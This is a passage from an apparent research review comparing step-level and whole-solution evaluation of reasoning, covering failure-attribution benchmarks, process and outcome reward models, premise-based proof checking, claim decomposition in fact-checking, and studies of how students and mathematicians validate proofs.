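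Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without seeing any other. In the logs of one agent system in Who&When Pro, it picked the faulty step in all 311 runs from the agent's written reasoning alone. In another system's logs, it did so in 95% of 3,276 runs. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found the faulty step in 59% of the first system's 311 runs.

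A second benchmark, AFTraj, contains both inserted and natural errors. The classifier, now reading only the current turn, located 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which saw every turn so far, located 48% and 55%. An evaluator that looks at one step in isolation seems to have an advantage on inserted errors. Part of the contrast may come from the subject matter, since all the coding failures were inserted and most of the failures on agent tasks were natural. On agent tasks alone, the gap between the classifier's two rates shrank from 46 points to 12.5, and the sample was too small to rule out a gap of zero.

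These cues do not fully explain the high scores on Who&When Pro. When Xu and Gao reworded the faulty steps, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed, so ordinary models do not appear to rely on the phrasing. Still, if the text of a single step reveals an error, judging in one pass and judging step by step should both find it, and the benchmark will show little difference between them.

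### Process and outcome reward models

Studies of process and outcome reward models seem to offer another comparison. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* trained both kinds of model in 2022. A language model wrote 96 solutions to each grade-school problem, and the reward model's scores determined which one to keep.

| How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning despite a right answer |
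|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models chose much better solutions than a majority vote did, but the two models hardly differed. For the last column, people checked 200 solutions per method, so 4.4% and 3.5% are about nine and seven solutions. The way raters' disagreements are counted changes the error rates more than the choice of reward model does. Counting only errors that both raters saw gives about 0.5% for each model, while counting errors that either rater saw gives 8.3% and 6.5%.

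Both models gave a score after every step and differed only in their training labels, so the experiment also does not compare a single verdict on a whole solution with verdicts on each step. The researchers found that the outcome model's scores agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. On grade-school problems, faulty reasoning seldom produces the right number, so a model trained to predict the answer may learn to recognise faulty steps. The process model also started from the outcome model's parameters and learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, which would have made the two models more alike.

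In early experiments, the researchers used the scores to choose the best candidate after each step instead of waiting for complete solutions. This raised the share of wrong final answers by one to two percentage points.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision, using harder competition problems. Their process model was better than their outcome model at picking solutions with the right final answer from a large set. But the two models were trained on different kinds of labels, so the result shows that richer labels can train a better selector but leaves open whether a given evaluator finds more errors when it reads step by step.

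### Choosing a good answer and finding an error

Selection depends only on how an evaluator ranks candidates for the same problem, so an evaluator can choose the right solution and still fail to detect a flawed one. For example, a model that scores a sound solution at 0.99 and a flawed one at 0.97 will choose the sound one, but with a rejection threshold of 0.5 it will also accept the flawed one.

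An evaluator that gives only accept-or-reject verdicts cannot rank the solutions it accepts. Ma and colleagues had experts score 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then asked different evaluators to choose the best proof for each problem. When o3 gave only correct-or-incorrect verdicts, the chosen proofs averaged 2.48 points out of 7. An evaluator that combined five runs of o3, each scoring from 0 to 7, chose proofs averaging 4.14, close to the 4.62 that perfect choices would have averaged. This evaluator also had a reference solution and a marking scheme, so the finer scale accounts for only part of the improvement.

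Step labels estimated from sampled continuations can widen the gap between selecting and detecting, because they reward any step from which a model can still reach the right answer. Pandit and colleagues criticize process reward models in general for this, which is too broad because some learn from human labels.

Version A of the worked example shows the difference. Its second step wrongly factors x² − x − 6 as (x + 3)(x − 2). A capable model that continues from there might substitute −3 and 2 into the original equation, find that both fail, go back and reach the right answer, 3. If it does so in six of eight attempts, the estimated chance of success is 75%, and the wrong step looks promising. That estimate is useful for choosing which partial solution to continue but misleading as a guide to where the mistake is.

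On Hard2Verify, the process reward models mostly failed to locate errors even when they rejected the solution. Of the flawed solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rejected 78% but located the first error in only 28%. UniversalPRM-7B was the best of the six process reward models at labelling individual steps, with a balanced F1 of 60.3, but it accepted only 28% of correct solutions. Its score for locating the first error was 26.0, well below the Qwen model's.

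## How much of the solution a step judge needs to see

Step judges in the experiments so far saw different amounts of text. Tyen and colleagues showed GPT-4 the solution up to the current step, while Pandit and colleagues showed their models all of it. A judge can also see only the step and its premises (the earlier statements it relies on), or the step alone.

In version A of the worked example, a judge who sees only step 2, "So (x + 3)(x − 2) = 0", has nothing to check it against. With step 1, its premise, the judge can catch the wrong sign. A judge who sees step 3 with only step 2 will accept the inherited error, but one who sees all the earlier text can trace it back to step 2 and reject step 3 as well, as some labelling rules require. A judge with the full solution also sees the later steps, which helped evaluators in the GPRM study recognise detours that looked like errors at first.

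Extra text can also distract a judge. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) point to earlier evidence that models are worse at solving word problems that contain irrelevant information. They argue that a judge should therefore see only a step's premises. But this requires deciding what the judge needs before it reads the step.

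### People judging single steps of an argument

In 2020, the research organisation Ought tested whether people who each see a small part of an argument can together judge all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, choosing one they could label true or false with at least 90% confidence. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert picked quotes from the review to rebut the argument.

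Each argument came in three versions:

- No evidence: the judge sees only the claim.
- One step: the judge sees the claim, quotes that support it and quotes that rebut it.
- Two levels: the claim rests on several subclaims, and each subclaim rests on quotes. Each step has its own rebuttal quotes.

In the two-level version, each judge was meant to see only one step. Some judged how likely a subclaim was to be true, given its quotes. Others had to assume that all the subclaims were true and judge how likely the main claim was. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if every step seemed likely to be valid, which is the any-flag rule applied to an argument.

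Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 51 arguments, 49 of which had enough judgements on every step. Of those 49 claims, 24 were true and 25 were false. The two-level arguments averaged 4.2 steps. To get one verdict per step, Ought took a percentile of the judges' probabilities and compared it with a threshold. It fitted the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each version, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. The first two rows below cover all 51 arguments.

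| Evidence | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 25 | 26 of 26 | 0.55 |
| One step | 9 of 25 | 24 of 26 | 0.65 |
| Two levels | 10 of 24 | 24 of 25 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of about 0.51, so the judges without evidence were close to chance. The gains in the other two rows came entirely from accepting more true claims. Even so, the judges of two-level arguments rejected 14 of the 24 true claims (58%).

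The difference between 0.65 and 0.69 means little, because 34 correct verdicts out of 49 give a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.81, even leaving aside the fitting. The result also depends heavily on the chosen settings. Accuracy on two-level arguments was 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75%.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, which helps explain why the settings mattered so much. They also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average probability above 50%, even in arguments for false claims. The best setting for two-level arguments used the 1st percentile, which is practically the lowest judgement, and a threshold of 23%. Each argument had about 32 judgements, so one very sceptical judge could cause it to be rejected.

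Ought then read the arguments that the judges had got wrong in the setting with the 25th percentile. The judges had accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had missed that key evidence was absent. In one of the eight, the claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political, that its reception was too, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them showed that the reviewer was excited because of the political statement, and the reviewer actually admired the film's artistic take on history. The judges could see every subclaim, so seeing more of the argument would not obviously have helped. The rebutter could not point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review.

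Seeing more of the review would have helped with another false claim, that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats" to insult them as immature adults. Other remarks in the review made their age clear, including that one was a college graduate, but they were scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal had room for only 200.

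The judges also rejected 12 true claims in this setting. In six cases the evidence was indirect, such as a paragraph that conveys admiration for a film without praising it in any single sentence. Short quotes from such a paragraph support the claim only weakly.

No group in the experiment read the whole review or a complete two-level argument. The judges of one-step arguments came closest, because they saw their entire argument. They did about as well as the people who judged two-level arguments piece by piece, but they had less evidence. The experiment therefore shows that people can make some use of fragments of an argument, but not whether seeing only fragments makes them less accurate. Ought's staff wrote the claims knowing the purpose of the experiment, and they chose claims that suited two-level arguments, so other claims might be harder to judge piece by piece.

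### Checking a step under its premises

Mathematical solutions suit this approach better than film reviews, since most steps rest on a few identifiable earlier ones. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it and from which nothing can be removed. Their method, which they call premise-augmented reasoning chains, has three stages:

1. For each step, a model reads all the earlier steps and lists the premises.
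2. The model checks the step for mathematical errors by looking at it alone, then checks whether it follows logically from its premises.
3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passes its own checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program marks it as an inherited error.

In the comparison method, the model sees the problem and all the earlier text, and chooses among the same labels in a single call. The test set has 607 solutions to math word problems and competition problems. A small Llama model wrote most of the solutions. Some contain natural errors, and others contain errors that GPT-4o inserted. The model o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with five of its error labels.

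The main result is a gain in accuracy of 6 to 16 percentage points. The next table shows each model's accuracy on the four sources of problems, with full context before each arrow and with premises after it.

| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 → 64.5 | 60.2 → 54.9 | 55.1 → 59.2 | 59.5 → 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 → 81.9 | 69.8 → 75.5 | 63.5 → 72.5 | 69.5 → 76.5 |
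| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.9 → 69.7 | 56.3 → 66.0 | 55.9 → 65.4 | 56.3 → 68.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 63.6 → 79.4 | 65.1 → 75.6 | 63.1 → 70.3 | 65.0 → 77.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 → 80.6 | 67.5 → 77.3 | 62.5 → 74.4 | 62.2 → 78.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7 → 72.3 | 63.0 → 69.5 | 64.6 → 69.9 | 64.5 → 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 → 79.8 | 66.5 → 76.5 | 68.6 → 73.0 | 69.4 → 79.4 |

Accuracy rose in every one of the 28 comparisons except the smallest Llama on MATH, a set of competition problems. But the gain varied greatly by type of step, as the results on GSM8K solutions with wrong answers show. Each figure is the percentage of steps labeled correctly.

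| Evaluator and context | Correct steps | New errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, full context | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, full context | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The largest improvement by far is on inherited errors, which the program identifies by following links. Under full context, the model has to recognise on its own that a step inherits an error, and it gets no credit for flagging the step as an ordinary error. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from a better way of labelling inherited errors. The gain on new errors, 7 points for GPT-4o and 14 for the Llama model, is better evidence that the model judges a step more accurately when it sees less of the solution.

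Another result suggests that the exact choice of premises may not matter much. Qwen 2.5 7B missed between 27% and 40% of the true premises, depending on the dataset, yet its accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave it the reference premises instead, its accuracy changed by at most about 2 points. If the benefit came from seeing exactly the right lines, better premises should have helped more. Splitting the judgement into separate questions may explain some of the improvement.

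The method also flags more sound steps. In MATH solutions that reached the right answer, where nearly all steps should be correct, GPT-4o's accuracy on steps fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, Llama 3.1 70B's from 96.2% to 77.9% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 90.6% to 51.0%. If one flagged step is enough to reject a solution and the verdicts are independent, GPT-4o's drop would cut the share of correct seven-step solutions that it accepts from about 90% to 55%. The cut would be smaller if false flags clustered in the same solutions, but a user who wants a verdict on the whole solution could well be worse off.

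### Rewriting a proof so that its parts stand alone

In a long proof, a step may rely on a definition several pages back, or on an assumption that holds only within one case. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* deals with this by rewriting the proof before checking it. The aim is to borrow the modular structure of proofs in formal languages such as Lean, which a computer can check, while keeping ordinary mathematical prose. One language model carries out all four stages:

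1. It rewrites the proof as self-contained modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. The prompt forbids it to repair mistakes. Further calls compare the modules with the original and send unfaithful ones back for correction.
2. It checks each module in a separate call. The judge sees the module, any premises it inherits from the section it belongs to, and the statements of other results it cites. It assumes that those results are true but must check that their conditions hold.
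3. It calibrates the flags. This call sees the original solution, the rewritten version and every objection, dismisses the false alarms and gives a verdict on the original text.
4. It repeats the process several times and counts an error that any of the runs reports.

The rewriting can expose errors like one in a solution to problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution proves that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. The proof of a later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That does not follow, since a set containing 1 and −2 can satisfy the earlier statement. In the rewritten proof, the lemma's module includes the exact earlier statement, so the judge can compare what was proved with what the lemma uses. A reader of the original might only vaguely remember an earlier result about signs.

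The researchers also prove that the input to each check need not grow with the proof. If every module has at most L characters and modules are nested at most D levels deep, a module can cite at most L others and inherit from at most D. The judge's input is then at most about L(L + D + 1) characters, however many modules there are. The result assumes that the proof can be rewritten into such modules, and it does not show how accurate the judge will be. For accuracy, they rely on evidence that models do worse as their input gets longer.

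Their hardest test uses AI systems' attempts at research problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set the problems and referee the answers. The set has 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, and referees identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 as the model, a single run of the method found 66% of the errors at 77% precision. A baseline that read the whole proof and listed its errors found 54% at 76% precision. Precision was nearly equal, so greater strictness doesn't explain the gain, but the gain is only about three errors. GPT-5.5 also merged the referees' reports into the list of errors and decided whether each flagged error matched one on the list, so the evaluation isn't fully independent of the model under test.

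On the corrected research papers, the method outperformed its baseline with each of three sizes of GPT-5.4. Even after eight runs, both methods missed about 40% of the known errors.

In the Hard2Verify comparison, both the modular method and the baseline label every step, but the baseline does so in one call with the full solution in view. The comparison therefore doesn't test step verdicts against a whole-solution verdict. After eight runs, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, and the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof than the baseline.

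To see where the advantage comes from, the researchers removed parts of the method and repeated the test on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini.

| What the model does | Result |
|---|---|
| Reads the rewritten proof and the original steps in one call | Better than the baseline, worse than the full method |
| Checks modules separately, with no review of the flags | Worse than the baseline |
| Judges each original step in its own call, with the full solution in view | More precise but finds fewer errors, and needs six runs to match the recall of one baseline call |
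| Judges each original step in its own call, seeing only the step and the problem | Worse than the previous version in both precision and recall |

Rewriting the solution helps even when the model then reads all of it at once. Checking steps separately does worse than the baseline unless a later call reviews the flags alongside the original solution. Showing the judge less at a time is evidently only part of why the method works. Splitting alone also takes many more calls. With about nine steps per solution, it needs six runs, or about 56 calls, to reach the recall that the baseline gets from one call.

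The last two rows compare a step judge that sees the least of the solution with one that sees the most. After four runs, the judge that saw only the step and the problem had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61. Hard2Verify's labels put this judge at a disadvantage because they count a step as wrong if it inherits an earlier error, which the judge can't see. Its lower precision suggests that it also marks sound steps as wrong when it can't see their justification, although finding fewer of the wrong steps would lower precision too.

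### Making the judge write out what a step relies on

A judge can have access to everything and still have to state which parts a step uses. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, asks an AI agent to expand each step into a more detailed derivation that keeps the original line of reasoning. The idea is that a flaw will show up as a failure to fill in the details. For every step, the agent lists three kinds of support:

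- Γ, the statements, definitions and assumptions from the proof itself that are in force at that point.
- Σ, results from outside the proof, each with a proof or a precise source.
- T, the background rules and trivial facts that need no citation.

A step with conclusion *a* is valid if *a* follows from Γ and Σ together by the rules in T. The agent marks each step as verified, flawed or open, and can split a step that is too coarse. It may call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and it must then recheck the objection. It accepts the proof once every step is verified, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five attempts in a row.

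Sun tested this on 21 proofs from First Proof and compared it with three simpler methods. The figures are averages over three runs, and rejecting a flawed proof counted only if the evaluator also identified a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs rejected, of 10 | Correct, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| One prompt, Codex 5.4 | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
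| Sentence by sentence, Codex 5.4 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent rejected all ten flawed proofs, while a single prompt to the same underlying model rejected eight. The agent also failed to verify three valid proofs. Reading sentence by sentence without the special structure gave the same number of correct verdicts, with one more valid proof accepted and one fewer flawed proof rejected. With 21 proofs, that difference could easily be chance. Sun treats the structure as indispensable, but the abstract of a later version, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, is more cautious.

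Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from First Proof material on the internet, which is plausible because the problems and expert comments are public. But Sun also used a different prompt for the GPT-5.4 baseline, so it is unclear whether a better whole-proof prompt would have closed the accuracy gap.

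The three valid proofs that the agent failed to verify show that a judge may need information that is not in the solution. One proof concerns a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group. Specialists in that area assume such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, but the general definition does not require this. The agent would not add this assumption, and the proof is not valid without it. The agent verified the proof when Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

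The other two proofs divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The matrix is only stated to be positive semi-definite, which allows some of those entries to be zero. Experts know that the matrices used in this setting normally have positive diagonals. Showing the agent more of the proof would not have helped in any of the three cases, because the authors had not written the convention down.

### When splitting makes fact-checking worse

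Fact-checkers often split a text into short claims, look up evidence for each and combine the verdicts. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) compared this with checking the undivided text. They tested three ways of splitting with several evaluators, including the fact-checking models AlignScore and MiniCheck. The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50.

| Text and evaluator | Undivided | Range over the splitting methods |
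|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 to 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 71.1 to 76.8 |
| Chatbot answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 56.3 to 59.0 |
| Chatbot answers, GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 57.9 to 67.3 |

Splitting hurt most when the evaluator already performed well. On Wikipedia claims, every splitting method made MiniCheck worse by 3 to 9 points, while two of the three slightly improved the weaker AlignScore.

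Some of the harm comes from splits that change or lose meaning. In one example, a chatbot wrote that the success of a Russian fighter aircraft will depend on several factors. One splitting method turned part of this into the claim that "one factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out what the factor affects. Another method omitted the sentence about success. Other splits dropped the causal link between two facts, or broke a simple statement into repetitive fragments.

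Better splits can undo this harm. Hu and colleagues had a model review its own splits for such mistakes and revise them. With GPT-4o mini on chatbot answers, this raised the balanced accuracy of the worst-performing method from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the 65.3 for undivided text.

Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple formula. Let A(k) be the evaluator's accuracy on a text of complexity k. Let e be the chance that faulty evidence spoils the check of the undivided text, and E the chance that bad splitting or faulty evidence spoils the combined check. The gain from splitting a text of complexity k₀ into parts of complexity k₁ is then

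A(k₁)(1 − E) − A(k₀)(1 − e)

Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak evaluator that is 80% accurate on the parts and 60% on the whole rises from 57% to 68% when the text is split. A strong evaluator that is 90% accurate on the parts and 85% on the whole falls from 81% to 77%. These numbers are illustrative, since Hu and colleagues did not measure e or E.

An experiment with texts of one to nine sentences fits this account. For a single sentence, the F1 score fell from 0.94 when the sentence was left whole to 0.85 when a model had to split it into nine claims. For nine sentences, the score rose from 0.62 for the whole text to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

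Other fact-checking studies also report mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and did not consistently help specialised models, yet cost two to four times as much. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting claims about numbers into sub-questions lowered performance, mainly because some sub-questions led the model away from the central fact. *CREDENCE* (2026), however, describes how an evaluator that judges a three-part claim as a whole can miss a contradiction in one part when the evidence for the other two is strong.

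Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation that also bears on proofs. They split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 smaller claims, and people marked the evidence relevant to each. The model then judged the original rumours. Its F1 score was 0.56 when the rumours were undivided and 0.63 when it received each smaller claim with that claim's evidence and correct verdict. When it received all the evidence again after each smaller claim, the score was 0.59, and the difference from 0.56 was not statistically significant.

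Narrow evidence apparently helped the model only when it came with correct verdicts on the small claims. When Akhter and colleagues removed the verdicts but kept the matched evidence, the score fell to 0.55, slightly below that of the undivided version.

### When less context helps and when it harms

Hu and colleagues found that weaker evaluators benefit most from splitting, while Mukherjee and colleagues found that bigger models gain more from premises. The results may differ because the tasks make different demands. A short factual claim is easier to check than a long one, and a weak evaluator has the most room to improve. A judge that sees only premises must also be able to accept a valid step without the surrounding argument. Llama 3.1 8B did this poorly, wrongly flagging many steps in competition solutions.

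The potential benefit of showing the judge only a step's premises also depends on the solution's length. Solutions in the premise experiment average 7.3 steps, with about 1.5 premises per step. The average step has about three steps before it, so restricting the judge to premises leaves out only one or two. In a forty-step proof, the average step has about twenty before it, so the restriction leaves out far more. The restriction doesn't necessarily save computation, because a model first has to read the earlier steps to find the premises.

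A narrow view of the solution works best when the step is a definite inference from stated premises, as in the olympiad lemma about signs. The judge then needs the exact wording of those premises, the definitions of the symbols and the assumptions that apply at that step. The assumptions are easy to get wrong. If a proof assumes that n is even for one case, a judge who still sees that assumption in a later case may accept an invalid step.

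Showing a judge less context makes it less accurate when the missing text would change how a careful reader interprets the step, as with the "kids" and "brats" in the film review. The same happens when the judge has to recognise errors inherited from earlier steps without a record of which steps failed. Mukherjee and colleagues' program supplies that record, so their judge can work from the premises alone. Even perfectly chosen premises don't help a judge find faults that require the whole text, such as an omitted case.

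None of these studies gave one evaluator all four views with the same prompt and the same false-rejection rate. The closest comparison, on Hard2Verify, was between judging a step alone and judging it with the full solution, and showing the full solution worked better. The evidence that showing premises works better than showing all earlier text comes from an experiment that also changed the questions and added a rule for inherited errors. For now, the safest choice is probably to show the judge a step's premises and definitions and provide more context on request.

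Letting a judge answer "cannot tell" may also limit the damage from showing it too little of the solution. Akhter and colleagues compared two models that labelled small claims. One was clearly less accurate, with an F1 score of 46 compared with 57, but it answered "unverified" more than twice as often. With matched evidence, its labels led to almost the same score on the original rumours (0.58 compared with 0.60), but scores varied a lot between runs, so this is weak evidence. The benefit also depends on how unresolved steps are handled. Sun's agent can leave a step open, but it rejects the proof if the step stays open, so it can still reject a valid proof because of a missing convention.

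## How people find errors in proofs, programs and model answers

In the experiments on models, researchers controlled how much of a solution the evaluator saw and whether it judged single steps or the whole solution. A person checking a proof can usually see all of it and chooses where to look. Most research on human checkers therefore describes how they read, and very little tests which ways of reading find more errors.

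### Students judging four short arguments

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight undergraduates at a US university who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student read four arguments by earlier students for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, where n is a positive integer, then n is also a multiple of 3. Only one argument is a valid proof.

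| Argument | What it does | Right verdicts at first, of 8 | Right verdicts at the end, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | Splits the problem into odd and even cases and makes several algebra errors | 4 | 5 |
| Valid | Shows that n² is not a multiple of 3 if n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Gap | Goes from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" without giving a reason | 4 | 6 |
| Converse | Assumes that n = 3m and derives that n² is a multiple of 3 | 2 | 7 |

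The students could answer "unsure" at first but had to decide by the end of the interviews. Initially, 15 of their 32 answers were right, which Selden and Selden liken to chance. That comparison seems a little harsh, because nine of the other answers were "unsure", and 15 of the 23 definite verdicts (65%) were right. By the end, 26 of 32 were right (81%).

The students rejected 10 of 24 flawed arguments at first and 18 of 24 at the end, and the number who accepted the valid proof rose from five to all eight, so they had not just become stricter. One student initially accepted the converse argument, saying that it looked like the muddled one. After several questions and 30 seconds of silence, she rejected it and explained that it should have started from n² = 3m.

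The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked questions throughout and sometimes explained the conventions of proof writing. No group of students reread the arguments without that help, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the second look and how much from the questions.

Most of the errors the students found were local, such as the equation n² = 9n² in the muddled argument. Only two students noticed that the converse argument proves the converse, and both had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview. Selden and Selden conclude that students check details and neglect structure. The converse argument is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because its second line, n = 3m, does not follow from its first, that n² is a multiple of 3. A student who asked why the second line was true would have found the flaw without thinking about the structure, so the students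 who missed it may have been poor at checking steps too.

Another difficulty is that an error in a step need not matter, as the muddled argument shows. One of its lines contains four mistakes, but the next line only repeats an earlier assumption, so nothing depends on the mistakes. The argument fails because its first case never reaches a conclusion about n and its second case reaches one without justification. Most of the students spent a long time trying to decipher the faulty line and did not seem to notice that it was irrelevant. A step judge would flag that line and so correctly reject the argument, but for a poor reason. If the rest of the argument were sound, the judge would still reject it, even though an editor could repair the proof by deleting one line.

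When asked how they read proofs, the students gave competent-sounding answers about going slowly and checking that each step followed. In practice, they relied a good deal on whether an argument made sense to them. One student said of the converse argument that she "liked it" and could "see it better than the rest". Such self-reports are a poor guide to how people check, which was also a problem in research on experts.

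### How mathematicians check a line

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians and asked them to think aloud. The mathematicians then read up to four harder number theory arguments at the level of an advanced undergraduate course.

Seven of the eight mathematicians first worked out the structure of an argument, mainly by noting what it assumed and what kind of proof it was, and then checked the lines. One, on reading that the muddled argument started with odd squares, looked further down to make sure that an even case followed, which can't be determined from a single line. Another rejected the converse argument at its second line because it assumed the conclusion.

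The mathematicians checked individual lines less formally than one might expect. Weber counted 225 times that a participant read a claim that could be judged.

| What the mathematician did | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the claim at once, without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after an informal argument | 33 |
| Accepted it after trying examples | 19 |
| Accepted it after constructing a short proof | 15 |
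| Accepted it for some other reason | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

Some of the example-based checks were systematic. One mathematician squared several whole numbers, saw that each square left a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 4, and concluded that a number with remainder 3 could not be a square. Other checks were very quick. One reader checked a general claim about powers of 3 by trying a single case, 3² + 1 = 10, and moved on. Both claims are true, and the mathematicians may have seen how to prove them without saying so. Of the 77 claims that they accepted on the basis of an argument, an example or some other reason, 71 came from the harder set, in which only one argument was flawed. The study therefore shows little about how often readers miss errors when they check claims in these ways.

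The verdict on a step can also depend on who wrote it. Six of the eight said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said they were more inclined to assume an odd-looking step was wrong if a student had written it, but would look harder for a justification if a colleague had. These are self-reports, and Weber did not test them by showing the same proof under different names.

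### Where experts disagree

The mathematicians disagreed most about the gap argument. All eight found the same gap, but they differed on whether the student was entitled to leave it. They all noticed that the argument could rest on a known theorem. If a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors, so the step from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" is immediate. Five rejected the argument, with reservations, and two accepted it. The eighth would not decide without knowing whether the student's class had already covered the theorem.

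In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two others to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in England. One of the two added arguments, which Weber had also used, is a purported proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its fifth line falsely states that every number with that remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder; 9 is a counterexample. The other, which was new, derives the integral of 1/x by taking a limit of the formula for integrating other powers of x.

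| Argument | Accepted by mathematicians, of 12 | Accepted by undergraduates, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 0 | 9 |
| Converse | 0 | 11 |
| Primes | 0 | 8 |
| Valid | 7 | 11 |
| Gap | 5 | 4 |
| Calculus | 6 | 11 |

On the three arguments with clear mistakes, the mathematicians detected them 100% of the time and the undergraduates 48% of the time. The mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three. Five of the 12 (42%) rejected the argument that Selden and Selden had called "The Real Thing", wrongly if that label is right. In Weber's study, though, only one of eight had rejected it, because of its awkward presentation.

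Readers could disagree like this because some spot a mistake that others miss, or because they notice the same things but apply different standards. The comments suggest that the disagreement came partly from different standards. One mathematician thought the valid proof had most of the right ingredients in the wrong order. Another suspected that the calculus argument worked but could not tell which definitions of the exponential and the logarithm it relied on.

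In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one calculus argument and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, which suggests that they had not merely overlooked a mistake.

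Disagreement on this scale is probably not typical of all proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the ordinary ones were valid. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and knew that their colleagues might not share their view. Solutions are therefore difficult to label when their arguments are unusual or leave something out. An expert's label on such a solution depends partly on personal standards, whether it covers a single step or the whole solution.

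### Do experts skim a proof before they check it?

Several of the mathematicians in Weber's study said that they first read a proof quickly for the general idea and then went back for the details. In a later survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a published proof before reading it line by line. If these reports are accurate, experts often form some view of the whole argument before they judge its steps.

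Inglis and Alcock tested whether readers skim proofs in a 2012 experiment with an eye tracker, which records where a person looks on a screen. Someone who skims a proof should reach its last line early. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line after 50% of their reading time, and the undergraduates after 66%. The figures were almost the same for the valid proof, even though a reader might well want to see its outline first because it has two cases and ends in a contradiction.

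Weber and Mejía-Ramos objected in *On Mathematicians' Proof Skimming* (2013) that averages hide differences between readings. An average of 50% could come from a mix of quick and slow first passes. They reanalysed the same data one reading at a time and concluded that mathematicians frequently skimmed. By their count, half of the 12 mathematicians finished a first read-through of the calculus argument within the first 30% of their reading time.

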